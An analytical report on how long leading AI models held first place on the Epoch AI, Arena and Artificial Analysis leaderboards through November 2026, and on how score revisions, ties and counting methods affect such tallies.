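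Only the minimum length of an unfinished lead is known. On the study's scores, GPT-5.5 Pro had led for 68 days by the end of June 2026, and its lead might eventually last much longer. Leaving it out would bias the results towards short leads, because a long lead is more likely to be still running when a study ends. Counting it as 68 days would make the mean too low. The median avoids much of this problem. It is 52 days with GPT-5.5 Pro included, and would be the same however long that lead eventually lasted.

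### Changes of model and changes of company

The September list shows how much the count depends on whether one follows models or companies. It has nine leaders in the year from o3-pro to Claude Fable 5:

| Model | Company | Release date | ECI | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 June 2025 | 147.51 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 October 2025 | 150.29 | 42 |
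| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 153.06 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 155.07 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 156.22 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 158.55 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 161.71 | 47 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 162.48 | unfinished in this data |

The leading model changed eight times, or about once every six and a half weeks, but the leading company changed only three times. OpenAI led for 161 days, Google for 23 and OpenAI again for 180, before Anthropic took over. In the other five changes, one OpenAI model replaced another.

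The first of these figures depends partly on the start date, because starting the count partway through a lead makes that lead look shorter. OpenAI had been in front since it released o3 on 16 April 2025, so its full lead lasted 216 days.

From GPT-4's release to Fable 5's, the leading model changed 17 times and the leading company nine times. OpenAI was in first place for 1,014 of the 1,183 days, or 86%. For most of that time it was replacing its own models, and other companies took the lead only occasionally, so counting model changes alone can give the false impression that several companies were taking turns.

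However, company changes are not always the better measure of competition. A lab that expects a rival's launch may release a new model to stay in front. If it succeeds, the company count does not change, even though the rival affected the release date. GPT-5.3 Codex, released the same day as Opus 4.6, could be such a case, but the shared date does not prove that either lab was responding to the other.

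### Whether Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026

Whether the last change in the table appears depends on when Epoch AI calculated the scores. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 had set a new ECI record of 161, one point above GPT-5.5 Pro. A social media post quoted in the article said that no Anthropic model had been first since Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In the July study, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead of Fable 5 by 161.29 to 161.00, so the lead had never changed. Fable 5 was ahead in the September data, 162.48 to 161.71, which meant Anthropic had led since 9 June.

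New results for other models can shift the two models' scores even if the two models themselves haven't changed. The collection of benchmarks was also growing. In its newsletter of 8 July, Epoch AI announced that it was tracking 13 more benchmarks, seven of which feed into ECI.

The 0.77-point ECI gap in the September data is small in practice. On a benchmark whose difficulty matches the two models, it would mean a score difference of about 4 percentage points if the benchmark is as steep as ARC-AGI, and about 1.5 if it is as shallow as WeirdML. A few new test results could plausibly create or remove a gap of that size.

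The effect on the count is much larger. With the July scores, the year in the table has seven changes of model and two changes of company, and Anthropic never leads. Fable 5 ended GPT-5.5 Pro's lead after 47 days, slightly less than the median. No other model in the September data, which runs to 13 August, scores higher than GPT-5.5 Pro, so without Fable 5 it would have led for at least 112 days, the longest lead since GPT-4.

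Epoch AI notes that refitting rarely changes the rankings significantly. That may be true of the ranking as a whole, but a count of leaders uses only the top position, where one small reversal can remove a leader. Such a count should therefore take all its scores from one calculation and be checked against another. When the question is whether labs react to a ranking, the scores published at the time are more relevant than later corrections. By that standard Fable 5 did take the lead, because readers saw it in first place in June.

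### Leaders from September to November 2026

OpenAI regained first place with GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra an ECI score of 166, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index. On the software engineering version, it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167, so Anthropic would have stayed ahead in a count based on programming alone.

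By 23 October, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were tied for first place on Epoch AI's index at 169, with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at 168 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166. Astra's score had risen 3 points since Lee's analysis, presumably because Epoch AI had added more test results. Most leaders had taken first place by a margin of 3 points or less.

Claude Fable 5.2 ended the tie on 9 November with a score of 174. Epoch AI listed Astra's 169 as the previous record. Fable 5.2 was the leader in Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November.

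If we use the September scores for Fable 5 and treat Opus 5.5 as level with Astra rather than ahead of it, the company series continues with leads of 86 days for Anthropic and 67 days for OpenAI, followed by another Anthropic lead. The model series is less certain because Fable 5.1 may have led briefly before Astra's release. Fable 5.1 was on Arena by the first week of September and scored higher than Fable 5.

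These additions make it possible to check whether leads have kept getting shorter since GPT-4:

| Leads that began in | Finished leads | Mean length |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6 | 65 days |
| 2025 | 7 | 45 days |
| 2026 | 5 or 6 | 55 or 46 days |

The lower figure for 2026 applies if Fable 5.1 led. Leads were shorter after 2024 but have not clearly shortened further, and the numbers are too small to show a further decline reliably. The large drop came when GPT-4 lost first place. This fits the more cautious explanation that GPT-4 was unusually far ahead when it appeared, and gives little support to the idea that competition has steadily intensified since.

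Fable 5.2 could have an unusually long lead. Its 5-point margin is the largest for a new leader since o1's 6 points in December 2024. The trend that Epoch AI fitted in September to record scores would not reach 174 until about mid-April 2027, more than five months after Fable 5.2's release. This estimate is rough because the scoring method has changed slightly and a rival could beat the trend, as Astra did.

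## Who has led Arena since 2023

Only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have led Arena's main text leaderboard since GPT-4 joined it in May 2023. The table groups consecutive top models from the same company until February 2026 and lists each model separately after that.

| Company | Leading models | First place from | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, then two versions of GPT-4 Turbo | 10 May 2023 | 321 |
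| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 26 March 2024 | 17 |
| OpenAI | April version of GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 12 April 2024 | 111 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 1 August 2024 | about 14 |
| OpenAI | August version of GPT-4o, o1-preview | mid-August 2024 | about 90 |
| Google | Gemini-Exp-1114 | 14 November 2024 | 6 |
| OpenAI | November version of GPT-4o | 20 November 2024 | 1 |
| Google | Gemini-Exp-1121, Gemini-Exp-1206, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 21 November 2024 | 88 |
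| xAI | Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | 36 |
| Google | Three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 135 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 102, with the next row |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro again | by October 2025 | see above |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 1 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 80 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 February 2026 | 124 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 10 June 2026 | 107 |
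| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 25 September 2026 | 5 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | 40 to 46 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 9–15 November 2026 | unfinished |

Most dates from July 2025 onward come from Arena's changelog, which records the day each model joined a board. Earlier dates come from announcements made at the time and may be off by a day or two. The table does not count OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as a leader, but it nearly tied Grok 3 in March 2025, and a stricter chronology might include it.

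Arena has released every leaderboard it has published since May 2023 as a public dataset. Each entry has a publication date and a category, and the text leaderboard comes in versions with and without style control. Anyone can therefore count every leader day by day, for all prompts or for one kind of prompt, using the scores published at the time.

### Exchanges within days

In November 2024, Google and OpenAI exchanged first place three times in eight days. Google's Gemini-Exp-1114 took it on the 14th, a new version of GPT-4o took it back on the 20th, and Gemini-Exp-1121 replaced GPT-4o a day later. Both Gemini models were experimental versions named after their release dates.

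A year later xAI's Grok 4.1 joined the board on 17 November and Google's Gemini 3 Pro on the 18th. This time the second model clearly scored higher. In the copy of the board that Cherry AI made in February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had 1,486 ± 4 points and the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 had 1,475 ± 4. Grok 4.1 had its day in first place, and is in the table, only because it launched before Gemini 3 Pro.

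Training a large model takes more than a day, so the labs in these exchanges can't have been reacting to each other in what they built. They may have been reacting in when they launched, since a lab can hold back a finished model or release it sooner. The exchanges also have a large effect on averages, because three of their leads lasted eight days in total and each counts as much as Gemini 3 Pro's 80-day lead.

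The headline of a newsletter article on Gemini 3 Pro, *Google Dominates Arena Leaderboards (For the Moment)*, suggested that another quick change was likely. The model soon lost first place on the web development board but kept it on the text board until February.

### The long leads of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6

Gemini 2.5 Pro had an unusually large lead. Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard* (2025) lists a Google model first on 22 June 2025 with 1,480 points, another Google model second with 1,446, and the best OpenAI model with 1,427. With a 53-point lead over the best OpenAI model, the top model would win about 58% of votes between the two. The two Google models were most likely versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which hold the first two places for July 2025 in MUFG's *Global AI LM Rankings in July 2026* (2026), a bank's summary of Arena's history. Google replaced its own leading model twice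 during the 135 days.

GPT-5 took the lead in August, but Gemini 2.5 Pro regained it by October without a new version from Google. The February 2026 copy puts GPT-5 even lower, with 1,434 points for its best version against 1,449 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Someone who rebuilt the chronology from the February scores would conclude that GPT-5 had never led.

Claude Opus 4.6 had a smaller margin but led for longer. The ordinary version joined on 6 February 2026 and the reasoning version on 9 February. On 11 February they had 1,503 and 1,505 points, and Gemini 3 Pro had 1,486. The reasoning version was still first on 8 April, according to MUFG's *Global AI LM Rankings in April 2026* (2026), and it stayed first into May at least. The table gives it 124 days, on the assumption that nothing displaced it before Claude Fable 5 arrived. Claude Opus 4.7, which joined on 17 April and scored almost the same,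 could have led for a few days in between, which would have been another self-succession.

Opus 4.6 lost first place, but its score fell by only two points in the nine months to late November. It ranked second in July and in early September. In mid-October it shared third place with 1,504 points, according to *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews. In the week to 22 November it was eighth with 1,503.

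### Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026

Fable 5 joined the board on 10 June and spent 107 days in first place, but the weekly reports of IT之家 show that its lead over Opus 4.6 was small. In the week of 6–12 July, Fable 5 had 1,505 ± 8 points and Opus 4.6 had 1,504 ± 4. The gap was 4 points at the start of August, 3 at the end of the month and 2 in the first week of September. By mid-October the two models were level.

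All of these gaps are statistical ties, so the votes never showed that people preferred Fable 5 to a model four months older. The lead also passed from one model to another by the same developer.

The next leader, Claude Opus 5.5, entered with 1,509 points, again only a few more than Opus 4.6. Counting such small gaps as ties would make Opus 4.6 a joint leader for 236 days, from February until the end of September. That run ended when Gemini 4 Argon took the lead by a clear margin. In mid-October Argon had 1,525 points, 18 more than Opus 5.5 and 21 more than Opus 4.6.

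### When the Gemini 4 models took over

The sources disagree about the dates of both autumn handovers. 杨 (2026), in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*, writes that Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 27 September, that it went straight to first place, and that Argon overtook it four days later. Arena's changelog lists Opus 5.5 on the text board on 25 September and Argon on 30 September.

The changelog is more reliable. It lists a version of Opus 5.5 on the web development board on 23 September, so the model cannot have come out on the 27th. Opus 5.5 joined a separate board for agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) on the 27th, and 杨 may have taken the date from there. Time zones could explain the one-day gap for Argon. By the changelog's dates, Opus 5.5 led for five days.

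The second disagreement, over Gemini 4 Carbon, is larger. 杨 dates its launch to 29 October and gives it a record 1,528 points from then on. In the weekly reports, IT之家 describes the week of 9–15 November as Carbon's first appearance, with 1,526 points against 1,522 for Argon.

杨 also gives 1,528 as Carbon's score on the board of 22 November, so the article has probably attached a later score to the launch date. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published on 28 October, confirms the launch. It reports that the model led Artificial Analysis' own index and that Google was giving it only to selected users. Limited access may have delayed Carbon's arrival on Arena, though Google had restricted Argon at its launch too. The best estimate is that Carbon took first place between 9 and 15 November, so Argon led for 40 to 46 days. If Carbon took first place on its launch date,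 Argon led for 29 days.

Carbon still led in the week of 23–29 November, when IT之家 reported 1,527 points for it and 1,520 for Argon. Gemini 4 Neon, another new Google model, tied for third with Meta's Muse Wonder at 1,512. By then Google had led for 60 days without a break. Claude Fable 5.2, which had set the ECI record on 9 November, entered the text board in seventh place with 1,503 points.

### The 35-day average

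In early 2026 a claim spread that the average leader on Arena keeps first place for about 35 days, drops out of the top five within five months and out of the top ten after about seven. Smith, on the website Aigazine, attributes the claim to an analysis by Arena of every leading model since mid-2023. The article does not explain whether the average is a mean or a median, or how it treats a model that regains the lead. Its other details fit a date in January, since it ranks o1 56th and Claude 3 Opus 139th, and by 11 February they had slipped to 61st and 149th.

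The chronology above suggests that 35 days is about right for the average length of a lead between 26 March 2024, when Claude 3 Opus ended the first run of GPT-4 models, and 18 November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro took over. In those 602 days, 18 leads began and ended, so the mean lead lasted 33 days, or 38 if the three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro are counted as one leader.

That average is too short for the whole history. Including GPT-4 and the two versions of GPT-4 Turbo that followed it gives 21 leads in 923 days, or an average of 44 days each. Smith says the average applies "these days", which fits the shorter period better, although the article also describes the analysis as starting with GPT-4.

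The leads also varied widely in length, so the mean of 33 days does not describe a typical one. Some ended almost at once because two launches fell close together, and others lasted for months. Leaving out the three shortest, which lasted six days, one day and one day, would raise the mean to 40 days.

The claims about the top five and top ten are harder to generalise:

- The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was fourth in February 2026 and 12th by 8 April, less than five months after its debut. It fell faster than the claim suggests.
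- GPT-5 was 26th after six months.
- Gemini 3 Pro was still ninth on 23 July, more than eight months after taking first place.
- Opus 4.6 was joint third after eight months and eighth after nine.

The two most recent of these leaders stayed near the top longest, so a rule based on the leaders of 2024 and 2025 already fails for those of 2026. Ranks are also an awkward measure of decline, because a lab can fill several places by listing each model in several settings. In the week of 9–15 November, Anthropic held five of the top eight places, all within 6 points of one another.

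The investor Tomasz Tunguz gave a similar figure in *The AI Colander* (July 2026), writing that the average leading model "maintains its crown for 41 days" and that the pattern wasn't changing. The footnote links to his older post, *Darwin's Finches in AI*, which appears to date from early 2025. The figure may have been accurate then, but it isn't evidence about 2026. When *The AI Colander* appeared, the last completed lead on Arena had lasted about three times as long.

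### Leads in 2026

If competition were still intensifying in the way that shorter leads are supposed to show, 2026 should have had the most changes. It has had the fewest:

| Year | Changes of leading model | Changes of leading company |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 11 | 7 |
| 2025 | 9 | 6 |
| 2026, to 29 November | 5 | 2 |

The leading model changed about every 41 days in 2025 and every 67 days in 2026. The four leads that began in 2026 and have since ended lasted about 70 days on average, twice the 35 days that Smith reports. Counting the two versions of Opus 4.6 as separate leaders would add a sixth change and lower the average to about 56 days, still well above 35.

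The reasoning and ordinary versions of a model can be counted separately or together. *Arena AI Model ELO History*, a chart mayerwin built from Arena's dataset, merges them and draws a single line for each lab's best model. mayerwin designed the chart to reveal models that get worse after launch, but it also suits a count of leading companies, because the lead passes from one company to another only where two lines cross.

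The numbers are small, and a single busy week could change them. In 2024, the lead passed from one company to another seven times, three of them in November. Even so, nothing in the record supports Smith's prediction that leads will keep getting shorter as 2026 goes on.

The longer leads don't mean that AI progress slowed, because new models kept getting better at difficult tests. The record on ECI rose from 156 to 166 between February and September 2026. On Arena, the average score of the top five models had risen from a little over 1,000 to nearly 1,500 in just under three years, but the leading score rose only from 1,505 to 1,509 between February and late September 2026. A shift in the scale cannot explain much of this, since the score of Opus 4.6 hardly moved over those months. Visitors to Arena had little preference for the new models' answers to everyday requests.

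The top models were so close that a new one could easily miss first place. GPT-6 Astra, which led the ECI in September, joined Arena's text board on September 11 but did not take first place.

### Monthly counts

The website BenchLM has published another count, of 21 changes of leader in 38 monthly snapshots, or about one every 54 days if taken at face value. Some errors in the count make it too high, and others make it too low.

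Monthly snapshots often miss short leads. A five-day lead like that of Opus 5.5 has about a one in six chance of appearing in a snapshot, and a one-day lead has about a one in 30 chance. Claude 3 Opus led for 17 days in spring 2024, which gave it little better than an even chance of appearing. In November 2024 the lead changed three times, but one snapshot before those changes and one after would show at most one change.

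Some of BenchLM's entries for 2023 are also wrong. They put Vicuna and WizardLM, two early open models, ahead of GPT-4. Vicuna led the first board, at the start of May 2023, but GPT-4 was not yet on it. MUFG's summary for July 2023 lists GPT-4 first, followed by two versions of Claude, with neither Vicuna nor WizardLM in the top five.

Later scores are consistent with MUFG. In the February 2026 copy, the original GPT-4 has 1,287 points, the best WizardLM model 1,185 and the best Vicuna model 1,173. GPT-4 would win about 64% of its votes against the WizardLM model. A board with all three would therefore have been very unlikely to rank GPT-4 below either, which means that some of the 21 changes never happened.

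MUFG describes Claude 3 Opus as ending "more than a year" of OpenAI's dominance, but Arena was less than a year old in March 2024. By then, GPT-4 had been on sale for a year and had led the board for about ten and a half months. Using the dataset's publication dates avoids most such problems, and counting every published board would show the short leads that monthly snapshots miss.

### Coding and mathematics

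Arena ranks models on programming in two ways. The coding category reuses the text board's votes on programming prompts. A separate web development board compares working websites that the models build. The two rankings had very different turnover in the summer of 2026.

In the coding category, Claude Opus 4.7 replaced Fable 5 as leader in the week of 6–12 July, and Fable 5 dropped to fifth. By early September, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 had 1,552 points each and Fable 5 had 1,551. All the leaders were Anthropic models, and none was new when it took the lead. The lead changed because existing models' scores shifted slightly.

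The web development board was much less settled. Gemini 3 Pro had led it after its launch in November 2025, but by early 2026, according to BestHub's *2026 AI Model Leaderboards*, Claude Opus 4.5 was well ahead with 1,510 points. In July the lead passed to a Chinese lab for the first of two times that summer:

- In the week of 13–19 July, IT之家 had Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in first place.
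- By 2 August, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led with 1,705 points to Kimi K3's 1,676.
- On 2 September, IT之家 reported that a new version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max had gone straight to first place.
- The next weekly report had the same Qwen model in fourth place.

That makes four changes of leader in about eight weeks. Two of them depend on the Qwen model's brief time in first place. Arena had added the model only on 1 September, so its first score may have been based on few votes, or the first report may have been mistaken. Without it, the lead would still have changed twice, each time from one company to another. Fable 5 led the text board throughout that summer, so anyone following only that board would have seen no change of leader and no Chinese model in first place.

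In mid-November, Anthropic again led the web development board while Google led the text board. The ranking of agents differed too. 杨 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 was first, Neon second, Carbon fourth and Argon 11th. Labs with different strengths can each lead a different board for months, and a reader who combines headlines from several boards may mistake this for rapid turnover.

Mathematics, like coding, is a category of the text board. A category has fewer votes than the whole board, so its confidence intervals are wider and its leader is likely to change more often by chance. The most difficult prompts, which Arena groups as "Expert", make up 5.5% of the total. If votes are spread in the same proportion, an interval of ± 5 points on the whole board becomes about ± 21 points in the Expert category, which is wider than most of the gaps between the leading models.

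Arena can also redefine a category. In October 2025, it removed prompts that only looked like code from the coding category and applied the new rule to old votes as well. A chronology of coding leaders recalculated after that date may differ from the one readers saw at the time.

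## Artificial Analysis: new leaders from new models and from new scoring rules

Arena's questions come from its visitors, while Artificial Analysis chooses the questions for its Intelligence Index and replaces them when they become too easy. It introduced nine versions of the index in 2026, and two of them changed the leader without any new model.

### Tests, weights and margins of error

Each test in the index gives a score out of 100. These are the weights in version 5.0.1:

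| Test | What the model does | Weight | Tasks | Index points per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Business projects | 15% | 91 | (rating) |
| AutomationBench-AA | Jobs across several office programs | 5% | 657 | 0.01 |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% | 100 | 0.05 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% | 132 | 0.11 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical jobs through a command line | 10% | 66 | 0.15 |
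| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research through a command line | 15% | 70 | 0.21 |
| CritPt v2 | Research-level physics problems | 10% | 40 | 0.25 |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual questions, with a penalty for invented answers | 15% | 3,000 | under 0.01 |
| HLE-Diamond | Expert-level exam questions | 10% | 1,000 | 0.01 |

A few difficult tasks therefore have a large effect on the score. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 on 27 October, Claude Opus 5.5 had 58 points and GPT-6 Astra had 57. One point is worth about five tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science or four problems in CritPt.

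AI judges score AA-Briefcase by comparing the models' documents, and Artificial Analysis converts each model's resulting Elo rating into a share of the available points with the formula (Elo − 500) / 2000. A gain of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the index. The judges are models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose models the index also ranks, and Artificial Analysis divides the judging among all three to limit favouritism.

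Luck also affects the scores, because a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Artificial Analysis repeats five of the nine tests, running each three or five times, and averages the results. We can estimate an upper limit on the remaining luck by treating every attempt as an independent draw with the model's average chance of success, p. A test with weight w and n attempts then adds a standard error of w√(p(1 − p)/n) to the index. Opus 5.5 solved 59% of Terminal-Bench-Science, which has a weight of 15 and 210 attempts, so that test contributes 15 × √(0.59 × 0.41 / 210), or about 0.5 points.

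Combining all the tests except AA-Briefcase gives a standard error of about 0.8 points for one model and 1.2 for the difference between two. The true figures should be lower, since models solve some tasks every time and others never. Even so, a one-point lead could easily be luck, while a lead of three points or more probably isn't. Rounding adds to the uncertainty, as it does on Arena.

The choice of weights can matter as much as luck. Opus 5.5 came first on only three of the nine tests. It beat Astra by 46% to 42% on FrontierCode but lost to it by 63% to 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science. Dropping FrontierCode and giving its 15% weight to Terminal-Bench-Science would move the gap 1.2 points in Astra's favour, enough to overturn a lead of exactly one point.

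### An entry for each reasoning setting

Artificial Analysis lists each reasoning setting of a model separately. Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest setting and 58 at its highest, which costs ten times as much per task. The leader is usually a model at its most expensive setting, which few customers would use for ordinary work. GPT-6.1 Sol came within four points of Opus 5.5 at about an eighth of the cost.

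A model's rank can depend on its reasoning setting. In December 2025, Aigazine listed GPT-5.2 at 73 points on its highest setting, tied with Gemini 3 Pro, and at 67 on its medium setting, behind Claude Opus 4.5 at 70. A lab could in principle take first place by letting an existing model reason for longer, and a count of leadership changes would include that.

### Leaders from November 2025 to November 2026

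The table gives the cause of each change in first place, including ties. Scores from different versions are not comparable.

| First place | From | Score | Version | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 73 | 3.0 | Release |
| Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 73 | 3.0 | Release |
| GPT-5.2 | January 2026 | 50 | 4.0 | Revision |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | above 50 | 4.0 | Release |
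| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | by March 2026 | 57 | 4.0 | Release |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 60 | 4.0 | Release |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 61 | 4.0 | Release |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 65 | 4.0 | Release |
| Claude Opus 5 | late July 2026 | 61 | 4.1 | Release |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 66 | 4.1.1 | Release |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | 7 September 2026 | 53 | 4.3 | Revision |
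| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 58 on version 5.0 | 4.3 | Release |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October 2026 | at least 58 | 5.0 | Release |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 65 | 5.0.1 | Release |

Releases caused 11 of the 13 changes after Gemini 3 Pro took the lead, and revisions to the index caused the other two. The changes in early 2026 are the least certain. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* warned that the lead might last only until Artificial Analysis finished testing OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released the same day. When two models launch together, one can lead briefly just because its tests finished first.

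In March, GPT-5.4 tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 57 points, and Claude Opus 4.7 reached the same rounded score in April. Its unrounded score was about 57.3, since Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Opus 4.8 a score of 61.4, which was 4.1 points higher than Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 may therefore have been narrowly ahead for about a week before Artificial Analysis (2026) published its results for GPT-5.5. Most headlines omit the decimals needed to tell whether Opus 4.7 counts as a new leader.

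Anthropic held first place alone for 102 days, from 28 May to 7 September. Four of its models led in that period, so the count of leading models rose by three while the count of leading companies stayed the same. Two of the three changes from one Anthropic model to another had margins of about three points or more. The third had a margin of one point. The Decoder reported Opus 5 at 61, Fable 5 at 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 59.

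Competition increased that same summer without any turnover at the top. xAI, OpenAI, Meta and Moonshot AI all launched leading models between 8 and 16 July, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). Six labs then had a model above 50 points, up from two in early June. Fable 5 stayed first, but its lead shrank from four points to one.

### The January 2026 revision

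Version 4.0 changed the order of the top three models although none of the models had changed:

| Model | Version 3 | Version 4.0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 73 | 50 | −23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 | 49 | −21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73 | 48 | −25 |

GPT-5.2 went from joint first to first alone. Opus 4.5 had been three points behind Gemini 3 Pro and was now one point ahead.

Artificial Analysis had replaced three of its ten tests. It removed MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge; LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles; and AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. It added AA-Omniscience, the first version of CritPt and a test of professional work. It also grouped the tests into four categories with equal weight. VentureBeat explained that the older tests had become too easy for the best models.

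The new lead was small. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* called the result a three-way tie. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* gave GPT-5.2 a score of 51, while another set of scores gave it 50. That one-point difference is as large as the lead in the other set.

A change like this is not evidence of a race in January, because no lab caused it. The new ranking may still be the better one. If the harder tests reveal a real advantage that the old ones missed, GPT-5.2 was already the best model when OpenAI released it in December, and a chronology should date its lead from then. A study of reactions in December should still use the version 3 scores.

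### From version 4.1 to version 4.3

Most revisions left the leader in place. Version 4.1, in June, had harder tests of how well models use software tools and lowered each of the top three scores by about five points. Fable 5 went from 64.9 to 60, Opus 4.8 from 61.4 to 56, and GPT-5.5 from 60.2 to 55.

In August, version 4.1.1 updated one test and replaced the AI models that graded three others. Artificial Analysis found that most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 each took first place by less than that, so even a minor update could change the leader.

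Artificial Analysis released four new versions of its index in September. It had held back updates to keep the index stable during the major launches, but decided that progress was too fast to wait for version 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It released version 4.2 on 4 September, the day after it tested GPT-6 Astra. That version ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first and Astra second. Version 4.3 followed on 7 September, according to the changelog on *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*. In its announcement, Artificial Analysis had the two models tied at 53.

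The replacement of one test explains much of this. Fable 5.1 had scored 91.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) described on 1 September as narrowly the best result so far. Version 4.3 replaced that test with Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which Astra scored 59% and Fable 5.1 scored 52%. The new test has a weight of 10%, so Astra's 7-point lead on it gives Astra a 0.7-point advantage over Fable 5.1 on the index. Version 4.3 also added AutomationBench-AA, on which Astra had the highest score of any model.

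The tie required both Astra's release and the change in tests, although the headline of Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), published two days later, could suggest that the release alone produced it. Astra was second on the index until the tests changed. The table lists the cause as a revision because that was the last step.

Artificial Analysis had planned the changes for version 5 but brought them forward. If it had waited until October, Astra would probably never have shared first place, because Opus 5.5 took the lead on 22 September, according to Artificial Analysis' *Articles*. The decision to publish early therefore added one more leader to the record, though nothing suggests that the company chose the date to help OpenAI.

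### Version 5 and the Progress Index

Version 5 kept Opus 5.5 in first place, but its scores can't be compared with earlier ones. Fable 5 had 64.9 points in June 2026, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives its successor 65 in November. A chart of the published scores would show almost no progress between them, even though Fable 5 had only 50 points on version 4.3 in September and version 5 is harder still on many models. The same chart would show the best score falling from 66 to 53 in the first week of September.

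Earlier revisions had also broken the series, but version 5 was an unusually large change. It replaced four of the previous version's tests with new or upgraded ones and changed the weights. Sebastian Raschka, who displays the scores in a gallery of model designs, keeps version 5.0 totals separate from those of version 4.3.2. Some models in the gallery have only a version 4.3.2 total, so a conversion between the versions would have to leave them out.

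Gaps between models changed as much as the scores. The best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was three points behind the leader on version 4.3 and 12 points behind on version 5. (Moonshot had not yet released the model's files.) Anyone who used these gaps to judge how close the competition is would have reached opposite conclusions on consecutive days.

Alongside version 5, Artificial Analysis launched a second measure for comparisons over time, the Progress Index. It uses item response theory, as ECI does, and places all models on one continuous scale. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* now plots progress over time with this index and uses the Intelligence Index to compare current models.

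The Progress Index is better for counting leaders over a long period, because its scale does not restart when the tests change. As with ECI, though, new results can change who led in the past. The index also dates only from October 2026, so labs cannot have reacted to its rankings before then.

For the Intelligence Index, the safest method is to treat each version as a separate series and count only the changes of leader within it. This excludes the two changes caused by revisions and leaves 11. It can miss a real change if a lab releases a model on the day the version changes, so the dates around each revision need checking by hand.

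### A leader that customers could not use

Claude Fable 5 ranked first on the index in mid-June 2026 but was unavailable. Anthropic had released it on 9 June, when The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reported its score of 64.9. A week later, when Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.1, it put Fable 5 first by four points but described it as "currently unavailable", and named Opus 4.8, with 56 points, as the most intelligent available model.

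By July Artificial Analysis was counting Fable 5's lead as unbroken since 9 June, including the time when customers could not use it. If the count included only models that customers could use, Opus 4.8 would have regained first place when Fable 5 became unavailable and lost it when Fable 5 returned. That would add two changes of leader without a new model or score.

For a customer choosing a model in mid-June, Opus 4.8 was the relevant leader. A rival lab also had reason to consider Fable 5 in its plans, because Fable 5's score showed that Anthropic could build such a model, and Anthropic might soon sell it again. But the rival was losing no sales to Fable 5 while it was off the market, so the pressure was probably weaker than from a model on sale.

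A lab can also take the lead before it has prepared a model for millions of people. Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on 28 October, while Google was offering it only to selected users. Such a lead is weak evidence that the lab rushed a public release or cut its safety tests short. The *AI Trends* charts label models without a public API (the interface through which other software uses a model), so readers can count leaders with and without them.

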